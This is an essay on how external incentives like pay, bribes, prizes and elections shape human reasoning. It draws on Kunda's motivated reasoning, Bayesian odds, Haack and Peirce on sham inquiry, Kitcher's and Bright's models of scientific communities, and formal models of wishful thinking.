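# How jobs, bribes and elections affect reasoning, compared with seeking the truth for its own sake

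## What does it mean to have a stake in an answer?

A person has a stake in an answer when they stand to gain or lose something depending on which answer they reach, which they state, or which is true. Salaries, commissions, bribes and elections all create stakes. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have asked whether people with a stake reason differently from people who want the truth for its own sake, and whether any difference is more than the common habit of favouring what one already believes.

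Upton Sinclair, the American novelist who lost the 1934 election for governor of California, gave a well-known statement of the suspicion. He used to tell his audiences that it is "difficult to get a man to understand something ...". *Quote* (O'Toole, 2017), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the wording to an extract from Sinclair's campaign memoir in the *San Francisco Chronicle* of 11 December 1934. Sinclair was explaining why the editors and publishers of California's big newspapers would not take his plan for old-age pensions seriously.

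Others had said similar things before him. Quote Investigator's *Long history of a famous quotation* quotes the politician William Jennings Bryan, who wrote in 1893 that there is no use arguing with a man whose opinion rests on "a personal or pecuniary interest" and that one can only outvote him. In C. E. M. Joad's *Common-Sense Theology* (1922), a character complains that no parson will admit an agnostic's arguments, because the parson's salary depends on the agnostic not refuting him.

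Joad's parson and Sinclair's editor are accused of different things. The parson will not *admit* the argument, though he could privately think it rather good. The editor does not *understand* the pension plan. If he saw that it would work and printed that it was nonsense to keep his job, he would be lying, but he would still understand it. Sinclair's claim is stronger: the plan really does look like nonsense to the editor, and it would have looked better to him if someone else had paid his wages. The second part may be false, because the publisher may simply have hired a man who already disliked pension plans. In that case, known as selection, salary and opinion go together although the salary changed nobody's mind.

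### Where a motive comes from and what it aims at

A person has an external motive when other people attach a consequence to reaching or stating an answer, such as pay, a job, a bribe or votes. An intrinsic motive is wanting something for itself, as a curious person wants to know how a lock works. Some stakes involve no external motive. A patient waiting for a biopsy result has a great stake in which answer is true, but nobody is offering her anything to believe either answer.

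Psychologists usually use the term "extrinsic", which is broader than "external" as used here. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, distinguish four grades of extrinsic motivation by how far a person has made the reason her own. A chemist might check a colleague's result because her manager will otherwise cut her bonus (external regulation), because she would be ashamed to let an error through (introjected regulation), or because she thinks checking is worthwhile, however dull (identified regulation). Her belief in checking might also fit with everything else she cares about (integrated regulation). Only the bonus is an external motive in the narrow sense. But none of the four is curiosity, and a chemist who finds the work tedious but believes that truth matters counts as extrinsically motivated on this scheme. "Wanting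 the truth for its own sake" can therefore mean enjoying the search or valuing the result, and a person can do one without the other.

Motives also differ in what they aim at. The psychologist Ziva Kunda based her much-cited review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), on the distinction between accuracy goals and directional goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular one. Kunda applied the phrase "motivated reasoning" to both. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that later writers mostly keep it for reasoning that a directional goal bends towards the wanted answer. This narrower sense is the useful one for questions about pay.

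Experimenters typically create an accuracy goal by attaching worse consequences to a wrong judgement without making any particular judgement more attractive. For example, Kruglanski and Freund, whose work Kunda describes, had people grade essays. Graders who expected to have to justify their marks, or expected the marks to affect the writer's life, relied less on ethnic stereotypes than other graders did. They had a greater stake in the answer, but no reason to hope that the essay was good or bad.

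Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of reasoner.

| | Accuracy goal | Directional goal |
|---|---|---|
| **External motive** | A forecaster whose employer pays her more the closer her forecasts come to the outcome | An adviser who earns a commission only if the client buys one particular fund |
| **Intrinsic motive** | An amateur who hears a bird in the garden and wants to know what it is | A scholar who is fond of her own theory and wants it to be true |

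The forecaster and the adviser both work for money, but only the adviser has a reason to hope for a particular conclusion. The scholar may earn nothing from her theory and still read the evidence in its favour. Being externally motivated is therefore different from being biased. Bias here means a systematic tilt away from what the evidence supports, and the risk of it comes from having a goal that favours one answer. Payment creates such a goal under some contracts but not others.

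Wanting to be accurate does not guarantee good judgement either. Kunda argued that people must also have a better method available and recognise that it is better, and sometimes neither is true. In an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, irrelevant details made people's predictions about a stranger less extreme. The effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their predictions, apparently because they were thinking harder rather than because they wanted a particular answer.

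People seldom fit a single category. Most intentional behaviour has several motives at once, according to Ryan and Deci. The adviser wants both her commission and clients who come back. The scholar's fondness for her theory is hard to separate from the standing other people have given her for it.

A person can also have both goals at once. Kunda discusses a 1976 experiment in which Berscheid and colleagues showed people a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. Viewers paid more attention to the prospective date and remembered more about that person. They also liked the prospective date better and rated his or her personality more favourably, and the extra attention did not account for the extra liking. Kunda's interpretation is that an accuracy goal made viewers pay closer attention, while a directional goal made them see the person as nice. She inferred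 both goals from the results, so her interpretation is plausible but unproven. It fits poorly with Tappin and colleagues' suggestion that the more a person wants a given conclusion, the less that person cares about being right. Hutmacher and colleagues reject that suggestion on the more general ground that people often hold several goals together, even contradictory ones.

Money may also not be enough to supply a directional goal by itself, although material gain is usually listed among the motives that might bias reasoning. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, Carpenter argues that such specific wishes matter only so far as they affect a person's sense of who they are. On this account, a man who hears that coffee is bad for him resists the news mainly because he thinks of himself as a coffee drinker, and less because he would miss the pleasure of drinking it. If Carpenter is right, a long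 career should bias judgement more than a single payment from a stranger would. But Palminteri and colleagues found a similar bias in simple reward-learning tasks that have no bearing on anyone's identity, though they leave open whether the same mechanism causes both.

### Confirmation bias and Bayes' rule

People also favour conclusions they do not want to reach. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, or to weigh evidence in its favour, whether or not one wants it to be true. For example, a man who is convinced that he is about to lose his job might take every curt email from his manager as a sign of it, even though he wants to keep the job. If he were engaged in motivated reasoning, he would explain the emails away.

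A task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960 gives a purer case, since nobody had a reason to care about the answer. Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind the triplet by proposing other triplets, and he told them whether each one fit. Typically a person guessed "successive even numbers" and then proposed only successive even numbers. If the rule was in fact "any numbers in increasing order", every proposal fit, and the person never learned that the guess was wrong. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed this and many other experiments and compared them with a claim the psychologist L. L. Thurstone made in 1924. Thurstone wrote that people with nothing at stake in a quarrel are "remarkably intelligent about weighing the evidence", and that they lose this ability once the fight is their own. Nickerson found nothing in the experiments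 to contradict the idea that bias grows with a personal stake, but he could not reconcile them with the idea that bias disappears without one, so removing the adviser's commission would not make her impartial.

(Nickerson himself uses "confirmation bias" for a motivated form as well as an unmotivated one, and many authors run the two together. Keeping the term for the pull of existing belief makes the comparison with pay much easier to state.)

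Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a standard against which to describe both biases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem*, it is central to theories on which rational belief obeys the laws of probability. Write H for a claim and E for a piece of evidence. The probability of H given E is P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), and the probability of not-H given E is P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E). Divide one by the other and P(E) cancels, which leaves the odds form:

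posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times as probable a person thinks H is as not-H before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), is how many times as probable the evidence is if H is true as if H is false.

Suppose the adviser puts the odds that the fund she sells is a bad buy at 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. She then reads a critical auditor's report. A report that critical is three times as likely if the fund is bad as if it is sound, so her odds should rise to 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent.

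The rule doesn't supply the likelihood ratio, which is 3 in this example. The law professor Dan Kahan stresses this point and locates the trouble in how people arrive at the ratio. According to his 2016 paper, *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, people derive it from their prior in confirmation bias, and from some goal unrelated to the truth in motivated reasoning. The adviser already thinks poorly of the fund, so confirmation bias would lead her to make too much of the report. She might give it a ratio of 6 instead of 3 and end at 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. Her commission gives her a motive to discount the report. If it leads her to believe that the auditor is incompetent, she will give the report a ratio of 1 and stay at 67 per cent.

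This adviser is a convenient example because her belief and her interest favour opposite conclusions. Most advisers probably think well of what they sell, so both biases favour the same conclusion. An observer who sees only the conclusion cannot tell which bias is at work, so researchers have had to devise special tests to separate them. Kahan adds that the goal may have produced the prior. Someone who wants to agree with their political group will tend to start with the group's opinion and then judge new evidence by it. That looks exactly like confirmation bias, although the wish to agree led to both the starting opinion and the way they judged the evidence.

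Kahan allows that judging evidence by one's prior beliefs may be sensible when checking it properly would be more trouble than a mistaken belief is likely to cause. But a person who does this will fail to correct a false belief even when someone gives them good evidence against it.

### Three things "reason differently" can mean

Asking whether stakes make people reason differently involves at least three questions: whether stakes change what people say, what they believe, and how they search for and weigh evidence.

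What people say is the easiest thing for a stake to change and the least informative about what they think. An attorney builds the best case for whichever side has hired her, and nobody supposes that she must believe her client is innocent. Nickerson distinguishes this deliberate one-sidedness from confirmation bias, which is usually unwitting, but concedes that the line is hard to draw in practice. People also say things they don't believe for reasons other than money. In expressive responding, they do so to show loyalty or attitude, as a party supporter might when a pollster asks whether the economy has improved. A study that records only people's answers can therefore find that a stake has a large effect on what they say without showing whether Sinclair's claim about understanding is true.

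A stake can also affect a person's reasoning without changing their beliefs, or the reverse. The forecaster may consult twice as many sources because of her bonus and still arrive at the probability she started with. An editor may weigh everything he hears fairly and still drift towards his publisher's opinions, because his job puts him at lunch with people who share them. The job has changed his beliefs, but he has not engaged in motivated reasoning. A person deceives themselves only if they come to believe a convenient claim by handling the evidence in a way they do not admit to themselves.

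A wish could affect how someone handles evidence at several points. Hutmacher and colleagues list recalling information from memory, seeking new information, evaluating it and, finally, revising the belief. Some researchers doubt that wishes can directly affect the final step. If they are right, a salary can change a belief only by changing which evidence the person considers or how much weight they give it.

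Memory and search are hard to study because opposite behaviours can have the same motive. A lobbyist who avoids her opponents' reports may be protecting her opinion, but so may one who reads every page looking for something to attack. People's ratings of a single study's quality are easier to interpret when the experimenter changes only which side its result favours, and researchers have collected this kind of evidence most often.

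## Does good inquiry need people who love truth for its own sake?

An older complaint about people with a stake is that they are not inquiring at all. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made this complaint in about 1896, when he wrote of "sham reasoning". Susan Haack (1995), a philosopher who has defended and extended his view, explains the term as pseudo-inquiry, in which the reasoner argues for a conclusion he chose beforehand and does not aim to find the truth.

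### Sham and fake reasoning

Her argument that this is not inquiry rests on a definition. To inquire, she writes in a passage quoted in *Sham Inquiry* on the website Butterflies and Wheels, is to try to discover the truth of some question. No evidence or argument could shake the sham reasoner's commitment to his answer, so he cannot be trying to discover the truth. For example, a man who has decided that his great-grandfather was innocent of a murder may spend ten years reading every document in the archives. If none of them could change his mind, he is gathering support for his belief rather than inquiring into it.

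Haack adds the fake reasoner, who does not care whether his claim is true and argues for it because he expects to benefit. For example, a lecturer might defend a fashionable thesis because journals are accepting papers on it, when two years ago he would have defended the opposite thesis. He is trying to find out which answer will get him promoted, rather than which answer is true.

Sinclair's editor may fit neither description if he really is trying to judge the pension plan but his salary biases the result. Haack allows for such people when she writes that inquirers do not always look for all the evidence they can or assess it fairly. They are inquiring badly, whereas a sham reasoner is not inquiring at all. But a sham reasoner need not know that he is one. Haack admires Samuel Butler's novel *The Way of All Flesh* for its hero's slow escape from self-deceptive sham inquiry. Unlike a sham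 reasoner, a bad inquirer would have changed his mind given some evidence, but a man may be the person least able to tell which of the two he is.

Peirce predicted that if sham reasoning became common, people would come "to look on reasoning as mainly decorative" and would lose their conceptions of truth and of reasoning. A juror who learns that each expert witness would have testified for whichever side paid him has little reason to listen to any of them.

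Haack (1996), in *Preposterism and Its Consequences*, applied the diagnosis to her own profession, academic philosophy. Her title comes from the historian Jacques Barzun, who mocked a system in which everyone must produce written research to make a living. She found it preposterous to suppose that the United States alone has some nine thousand people capable of significant philosophical work. She also quoted a journal editor, Gary Gutting, who observed that scholars commonly publish to certify their competence. Her complaint is partly about external motives, since a university that pays by the article gives people a reason to write articles whether or not they have anything to find out.

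Peirce called the motive "the most essential thing", in a passage Haack quotes at the head of *Serious Philosophy*. In an imaginary conversation that Haack (1997) assembled from his writings and Richard Rorty's, Peirce also says it is far better for people without real scientific curiosity to stay out of science than to obstruct it with empty books. That is a claim about results, and it does not follow from the definition of inquiry. Two attorneys may both be sham reasoners by Peirce's standard while the judge who listens to them learns what happened. The main dispute is whether science could work the same way.

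### Curiosity, usefulness and duty

Peirce's descriptions of the right motive range from a "craving to know how things really are" to a list of virtues, so he seems to have meant both a desire and an obligation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality whose essays gave rise to the discussion site LessWrong, treats these as separate motives in *Why Truth?* (2006) and adds usefulness as a third. He thinks each motive leads people to different questions.

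A curious person picks questions that intrigue her, and may prefer a hard problem with a small chance of success because it is more fun. Someone who wants truth because it is useful ranks questions by how likely the answer is to change what he does and how much that change would matter. Yudkowsky's example is a man who wants chocolate milk and wonders whether the local grocery has any. If he is going there for bread anyway, knowing the answer in advance has no value to him. A person who seeks truth out of duty picks questions that are important according to her ideals. She is also more likely than the other two to scold people who would rather not investigate.

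Of Yudkowsky's three motives for seeking truth, only curiosity and duty value truth for itself. But he thinks the third, usefulness, supplies a check that the other two lack. An engineer whose aeroplane crashes learns that something was wrong with her thinking. Someone who is merely curious may lose interest once the mystery is gone, before she has tested the answer, just as people were long content with tales of gods and heroes. He trusts duty least, because someone who reasons in the approved way out of duty and gets the wrong answer is apt to protest that he behaved properly. Yudkowsky still calls curiosity the most foundational of the three, mainly because he himself just wants to know.

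His profiles are armchair psychology, and only experiments can show whether curious people weigh evidence more fairly. But the point about checking is a real difficulty for Peirce. If people can love truth and still not test their answers, a field full of them needs something else to expose their errors, such as aeroplanes that crash or colleagues with a reason to find mistakes. External motives can help. One reader of the essay replied that he had sought truth to win bar bets and to deserve an A at school. Both rewards depend on getting the answer right, provided whoever settles the bet or marks the test knows the correct answer.

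### Choosing one's incentives

Oliver Habryka, who heads the team behind LessWrong, argues in *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality* (2019) that choosing one's rewards matters more than having the strength to resist bad ones. He once believed that power should go mainly to people with a good record of reasoning well in general. After four years in and around positions of influence, he had come to think that people form correct opinions on a subject largely because they gain money and social standing for being accurate about it. The same person can therefore be excellent in one field and badly wrong in another. He thinks powerful people often have less accurate beliefs than equally competent people without power, because their positions reward them for other things.

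On this view, the adviser paid on commission should find a job that pays a flat fee rather than rely on her resolve to be fair.

Habryka has similar advice about whom to answer to. An organisation that tries to answer to "the public" will be misunderstood by somebody. It then says less, which produces more misunderstanding, until only a public-relations department speaks for it. If it answers instead to a very small circle of like-minded friends, they will miss its mistakes. He recommends answering to a few trusted people, such as auditors or a board, who look closely and do so in view of a wider audience. He also warns that holding people to their stated principles can give them a directional goal. If others punish every change of mind as inconsistency, a person will try to defend an old opinion long after the evidence has turned against it.

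The evidence for all this is one man's experience of a few organisations. Habryka grants that accuracy in one field strongly predicts accuracy in another, in part because general thinking skills carry over. The argument also has a gap, because somebody who cares only about salary will take whichever job pays best, including one that rewards convenient beliefs. A person who deliberately chooses a job that rewards true beliefs therefore usually wants the truth already. Under Habryka's thesis, people still need that motive when they choose the job, but they can rely on its incentives afterwards.

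### Seven chemists and a prize

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher describes a community in which nobody needs to love truth, and asks whether high-minded inquirers might serve their community worse than people with baser motives. He imagines an experiment in 1787 that shifts the balance of evidence between two theories of chemistry from 51–49 in favour of the old one to 49–51. If every chemist simply followed the evidence, all of them would work on the old theory before the experiment and on the new one once the news had spread. Anybody who wanted the community to reach the truth would prefer to keep some chemists working on each theory. Likewise, in the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, but Kitcher thinks it was good that a few geologists kept working on continental drift.

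His simplest model concerns a molecule whose structure many chemists want to know. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Each method has a ceiling p, its chance of success with unlimited effort. With n chemists at work the chance is

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. Kitcher assumes that at most one method will work and that everyone can recognise a correct answer.

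In a small example, seven chemists choose between X-rays, with a ceiling of 60 per cent on the chance of success, and model-building, with a ceiling of 30 per cent. With k at about 0.69, each extra chemist closes half the remaining gap to the ceiling, so one chemist using X-rays has a 30 per cent chance and two have a 45 per cent chance between them. The table shows each person's chance of a prize, which is the chance that their method works divided by the number of people using it.

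| X-rays / models | Chance that someone finds the structure | Each X-ray chemist's chance of the prize | Each model-builder's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 / 0 | 59.5% | 8.5% | – |
| 6 / 1 | 74.1% | 9.8% | 15.0% |
| 5 / 2 | 80.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| 4 / 3 | 82.5% | 14.1% | 8.8% |

In Kitcher's example, seven chemists who love truth for its own sake are trying to find a molecule's structure, and each chooses the method more likely to give them the answer. A chemist working alone has a 30 per cent chance of success with X-rays and a 15 per cent chance with model-building, so all seven choose X-rays. Together they have a 59.5 per cent chance of finding the structure, but they will never find it if only model-building can reveal it.

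Suppose instead that the chemists care only about the prize. With all seven on X-rays, each has an 8.5 per cent chance of winning. One of them would have a 15 per cent chance as the only model-builder, so she switches. A colleague follows, because switching raises her chance from 9.8 to 11.3 per cent. A third stays where she is, because switching would lower her chance from 11.6 to 8.8 per cent. The field settles at five on X-rays and two building models, which gives it an 80.6 per cent chance of success.

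The best split here is four chemists on the first method and three on the second. Kitcher's general formula for the best number on the first method, out of N chemists, is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k, where p₁ and p₂ are the two ceilings. When the methods respond quickly to effort, the number of prize-seekers on the first method settles near p₁N / (p₁ + p₂), or 4.7 in this case, which is close to the best split even though none of them is aiming for it.

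The philosopher Michael Strevens used the same idea to explain why science gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and almost none to a rival who was a week behind. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he treats this rule as a way to spread effort across research programmes to society's greatest benefit. He argues that the rule suits science because a second discovery of the same thing adds little to the first.

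But the prize-seekers beat a peculiar sort of truth-lover, since Kitcher's truth-lovers want true beliefs for themselves. A chemist who wanted the structure found, no matter by whom, would look only at the table's second column. If all seven chemists were using X-rays, she would switch methods, because that raises the field's chance of success from 59.5 to 74.1 per cent. Chemists like her would keep switching until they were split four and three, and they would do slightly better than the prize-seekers. Kitcher sees this, but he regards such altruism as a different ideal of rationality from the traditional one and wants to know how "imperfectly altruistic" people might approximate it.

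*Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* objects that even ordinary truth-seekers would not all choose the same theory. It argues that with the odds at 51–49 they would suspend judgement and explore both theories, and that they would be drawn to a neglected field by what they might discover there. This is convincing for near ties, but less so where one approach looks plainly worse and somebody has to devote a career to it. Kitcher's model shows that ambition can substitute for altruism when altruism is scarce, but not that ambition is the better motive.

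Ambition does not always spread researchers across different methods. If a method yields nothing until enough people work on it, no one gains by switching to it alone, so a large community of prize-seekers can get stuck on one method, just as the truth-lovers do. Kitcher's remedy is laboratory directors who can take a whole group of graduate students with them when they switch.

The assumption that everyone recognises a correct answer is a bigger problem. *Novelty versus Replicability* (Romero, 2017) argues that the case for the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that the rule discourages scientists from checking those findings. Curiosity may not help much, if Yudkowsky is right that it fades once the mystery is gone. The dull work of replication would then fall to people who consider it their duty, need the result for their own purposes, or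 are paid to do it.

### Lying for the truth

Someone seeking a prize can also make up the result. Sociologists have often blamed scientific fraud on the desire for credit, and reformers have proposed to reduce it by making scientists care more about truth. Bright (2016), in *On fraud*, argues that this reform could lead to more fraud.

In Liam Kofi Bright's model, each scholar privately obtains a result that favours one answer to a shared question. Each then publishes an answer, and the community adopts whichever wins a vote. A scholar commits fraud if she publishes an answer other than the one her own result favoured. The model has three types of scholar:

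- A credit-seeker wants the community to adopt the answer she published.
- A truth-seeker wants it to adopt the true answer, whoever published it.
- A mixed scholar wants it to adopt the true answer and also wants to have published that answer herself.

Bright works through a case in which three scholars choose between two answers, J and K, by majority vote. The third scholar's result favours K. She could be in any of eight situations, depending on which answer is true and what the other two publish. If she seeks credit, she gains by lying in the two situations where both colleagues publish J, because she does better by siding with the majority. If she seeks truth, she gains by lying in the two situations where J is true and her colleagues disagree, because her vote decides the result. If she seeks both, she gains by lying in three situations.

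The truth-seeker's lie makes sense only if she distrusts her own result. Imagine a toxicologist whose test finds a chemical harmless, although she is fairly sure that someone contaminated the samples. The field is evenly split and will follow her. If she cares only about the field reaching the truth, she may report that the chemical is harmful. Bright calls this a noble lie. The field would side with a credit-seeker in her place whatever she published, so even a small risk of getting caught would deter the credit-seeker from lying. Bright finds this worrying because the people who might lie out of concern for the truth are those with the most influence, whose errors spread furthest.

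Scientists who compiled atlases of plants and crystals in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries drew an ideal specimen instead of the one in front of them, because they feared its quirks would mislead readers. They did so openly, and their colleagues approved. Today, a scientist who corrected her data for the same reason without saying so would be committing misconduct.

None of this shows that truth-seekers lie more often. The two situations out of eight may be common or may never arise, and Bright says that nobody can predict the effect of a change in motives without knowing which situations scholars think likely. In his model, people can also publish any result they like, whereas real journals may prefer striking ones, which would give credit-seekers a further reason to cheat. Bright also finds some support for W. E. B. Du Bois, the sociologist who insisted in 1898 that science should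 have truth as its only aim. Pure truth-seekers always face fewer temptations than mixed scholars do, so reformers who add a concern for truth to the desire for credit may end up with the worst of the three types.

A truth-seeker who is nearly certain of her own results has no reason to misreport them, so one solution would be to make scholars that confident. Bright doesn't recommend this, because such a scholar would trust her own experiment over everybody else's. Peirce has a better answer. In the sentence Haack quotes, he requires "intellectual honesty" as well as a love of truth. Bright's truth-seeker has only the love of truth, so she also needs a commitment to report what she found even when she believes a lie would serve the truth better.

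### A biased field of honest scientists

A scientific field can be biased even if its members are honest and want only the truth. Holman and Bruner (2017) describe such a field in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. Kitcher showed that a community can make good use of low motives, and they present their argument as the reverse of his.

Their example is a class of heart drugs. In the late 1970s many cardiologists believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged drugs by whether patients died. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks instead of years. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker method. These researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their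 method became standard. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began to test more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after the industry paid him. The companies had chosen him for his opinion, as Sinclair's publisher may have chosen the editor. The money may still have affected him, even though his opinion didn't change, because without it he might have come to share Lown's doubts.

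A computer simulation removes this uncertainty by assuming that money does not affect anyone's judgement. Twenty simulated scientists repeatedly choose between giving a drug and withholding it. Patients do well 50 per cent of the time without the drug and 45 per cent with it, but each scientist measures success in her own way, and some of these methods make the drug look better than it is. The scientists share their results, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and use whichever treatment looks better. Occasionally one leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of an established scientist, with productive scientists more likely to be copied. The company pays for extra trials by any scientist whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points.

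When the company funded scientists, the field was less likely to settle on withholding the drug, and the more the company spent, the less likely this became. The scientists who took the money reasoned exactly as before. Their colleagues changed their minds only because they were reading more trials favourable to the drug and accepting their results as reported. When all the scientists used the same method, the company could not select those whose method favoured the drug, so its money made no difference. A finding that sponsored trials favour the sponsor's product would therefore not show, by itself, that money had distorted anyone's judgement.

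Holman and Bruner added independent funding to their model, through a public agency that supported the most productive scientists. The field did worse, because the company's money had helped its favourites to qualify. It did better when the agency ignored trials that the company had paid for. They expect opposition to this rule because the agency would have to disregard work that scientists really did. In the heart-drug case, many of the researchers with industry money also had public grants.

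## Can a reward change what someone believes?

In 1988 the philosopher William Alston asked his readers whether they could start to believe, just by deciding to, that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain. To give them a motive, he imagined someone offering them $500 million to do it. A reader who wanted the money could say that he believed it, sign a declaration and fly a British flag over his porch, but he still wouldn't believe it, even if the offer were larger.

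Offering someone money to believe that the United States is a colony gives them a reason to want the belief, but the payment, unlike treaties and elections, is not evidence about whether it is true. People can take an aspirin or move house because they expect to benefit. But believing a claim means taking it to be true, and this claim looks just as false after the offer as before.

The mathematician Blaise Pascal faced the same difficulty in the seventeenth century. He argued that people should wager on God's existence, because they would gain infinitely much if God exists and lose little if he doesn't. He expected some readers to reply that they couldn't believe on command, and advised them to live as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until the belief came. Alston also accepted that people can influence their beliefs slowly, for example by choosing what they read and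 whose company they keep.

Alston's question is also almost completely settled, whereas Sinclair's editor was judging an untried pension plan on which informed people disagreed. His publisher also did not need him to change his mind quickly. A reward might influence a judgement like his even if it cannot directly produce a belief.

### The indirect route

Ziva Kunda's account of motivated reasoning explains how a reward could change a belief. She proposed that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational, and draw it only if they can find a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. But what they want affects which memories and rules of inference they use, and how hard they look for faults in unwelcome evidence. They don't notice that they would have used different memories and rules if they had wanted a different conclusion, so they keep what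 the psychologists Pyszczynski and Greenberg called an "illusion of objectivity".

Memory is the best-documented step. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong persuaded some people that introversion was a desirable trait and others that extraversion was. When asked to recall their past behaviour, the people who now valued introversion remembered more introverted episodes, and remembered them faster, than the others did. But extraverts who had learned that introversion was an advantage still rated themselves as far more extraverted than introverts did.

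A wish can also affect which rule a person applies. In a well-known puzzle, people learn that a witness said the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green, and how likely a green cab was before anyone testified. Most people ignore that prior probability when they estimate the chance that the cab was green. Ginossar and Trope asked some people to answer as the lawyer for the green cab company, and these people did use it, giving much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. Their goal of defending the company had led them to a better method, though Kunda conceded that they might just have thought harder, since the experiment did not show whether they would have used the same rule when it hurt their client.

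Sherman and Kunda showed people a detailed report of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. Heavy caffeine consumers who read that caffeine made the disease worse listed fewer strengths in the study's methods than people whom the result did not threaten. So did light consumers who read that caffeine slowed the disease. Both groups could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones, but they gave the stronger parts less credit.

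Together, these steps would let Sinclair's editor reject the pension plan with a clear conscience, because each of his decisions would pass for careful journalism. He thinks of the public scheme that went bankrupt before he thinks of the two that didn't. He asks who will pay for the plan, but forgot to ask who would pay for the new harbour. He has one economist's figures checked because they favour the plan, then prints another's hostile figures without checking them.

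An experiment by Klein and Kunda gave people a stake in someone else's ability. Participants watched a man answer a set of history questions perfectly, expecting to play a trivia game either with him or against him. His future opponents rated him less able than his future partners did, though still above average. The opponents also thought that luck mattered more in the game and that the average student was better at it. We would expect these extra beliefs from people building a case for what they wanted to believe.

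Omoto and Borgida told white men little more about a white woman than her tastes in things like food and colours. The men who expected to date her liked her no better than those who expected only a brief meeting, although expecting a date had increased liking in other experiments that gave richer descriptions. Kunda took this as a sign that people need some information to support a belief before wanting it to be true can sway them. She acknowledged that most of the evidence for her mechanism was indirect, since few researchers had observed people searching for that support.

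### What a pleasant belief is worth

Kunda's account describes the process but does not predict how far a belief will move. Economists have tried to predict this by weighing a belief's benefits against its harms. In a 2005 model by Brunnermeier and Parker, an optimistic belief makes people happier now, because they enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, but leads them to make worse decisions later. The best belief is somewhat too optimistic, because a slight exaggeration brings immediate pleasure and does little damage to decisions. In a related 2002 model by Bénabou and Tirole, fooling oneself also takes mental effort.

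Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, combine the two ideas in a formula. Suppose that a woman has glimpsed a pattern on a screen and thinks, with probability p, that it is the kind that may bring an electric shock. The belief that suits her best is

chosen belief = p − D / (M + 2λ)

Here D is how unpleasant it would be to feel certain that a shock was possible, M is the prize for an accurate answer, and λ measures how hard the evidence makes it for her to fool herself. Suppose p is 70 per cent, D is worth 50 cents, M is one euro and λ is 2. She will lower her estimate by 0.5/5, or ten percentage points, to 60 per cent. If the prize rises to €20, she stands to lose more by deceiving herself and lowers her estimate only to 68 per cent. Clearer evidence raises λ, which also reduces self-deception.

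In *Bayes or Pascal?*, the psychologist Francesco Rigoli (2026) models belief as an unconscious choice between whole beliefs instead of a gradual adjustment. A person first unconsciously estimates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule. She then compares what she would gain on average by accepting each one, and the one with the highest average gain becomes her conscious belief. For example, suppose accepting that the climate is changing dramatically is worth 10 to her if it is true and 2 if it is false. If she unconsciously gives it a probability of 20 per cent, accepting it is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 on average. If accepting the opposite is worth only 2 on average, she will believe in dramatic climate change even though she unconsciously rates it as unlikely. The chief executive of an oil company would lose a great deal of business by wrongly accepting climate change, so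 he may reach the opposite belief from the same evidence.

Rigoli's formula counts every incentive that a person expects from accepting a hypothesis, so as it stands it gives rewards too much influence over belief. Alston's reader would collect $500 million for believing that the US is still a British colony, whether or not it is, so under the formula the reader should easily come to believe it. Engelmann and colleagues' formula has a similar flaw, because a large enough reward would outweigh any fixed λ. Both formulas need a limit like Kunda's, beyond which people can't justify a belief however large the reward.

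### A weight on the odds

A simpler formula leaves out the bargaining. It assumes that a stake multiplies the odds of the outcome that pays by a weight, w:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × w

When w is 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose an investor owns shares in a small drug company and thinks its new drug is as likely to work as not, so her prior odds are 1. A trial then produces a result that is half as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1/2. Bayes' rule gives odds of 1 to 2, or a 33 per cent chance that the drug works. If her shares give her a w of 1.5, she ends with odds of 0.75 to 1, or 43 per cent. She has lowered her opinion of the drug, as she should, but may not suspect that she has lowered it too little.

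The economist Matthew Kovach gave rules of this kind a formal basis in *Twisting the truth* (2020). In Mayraz's version, from *Wishful Thinking* (2011), the weight w grows exponentially with the money at stake, so doubling the investor's shareholding would square w. With a w of 2.25, she would finish at 53 per cent, slightly more hopeful than before she read the bad news.

The same weight changes a belief more when the person is less certain. A w of 1.5 moves someone from 50 to 60 per cent, but only from 99 to 99.3 per cent. Someone who thinks a claim has one chance in a million moves to one and a half in a million. Alston's prize doesn't enter the formula, because it depended on what the reader believed and not on whether the United States was a colony.

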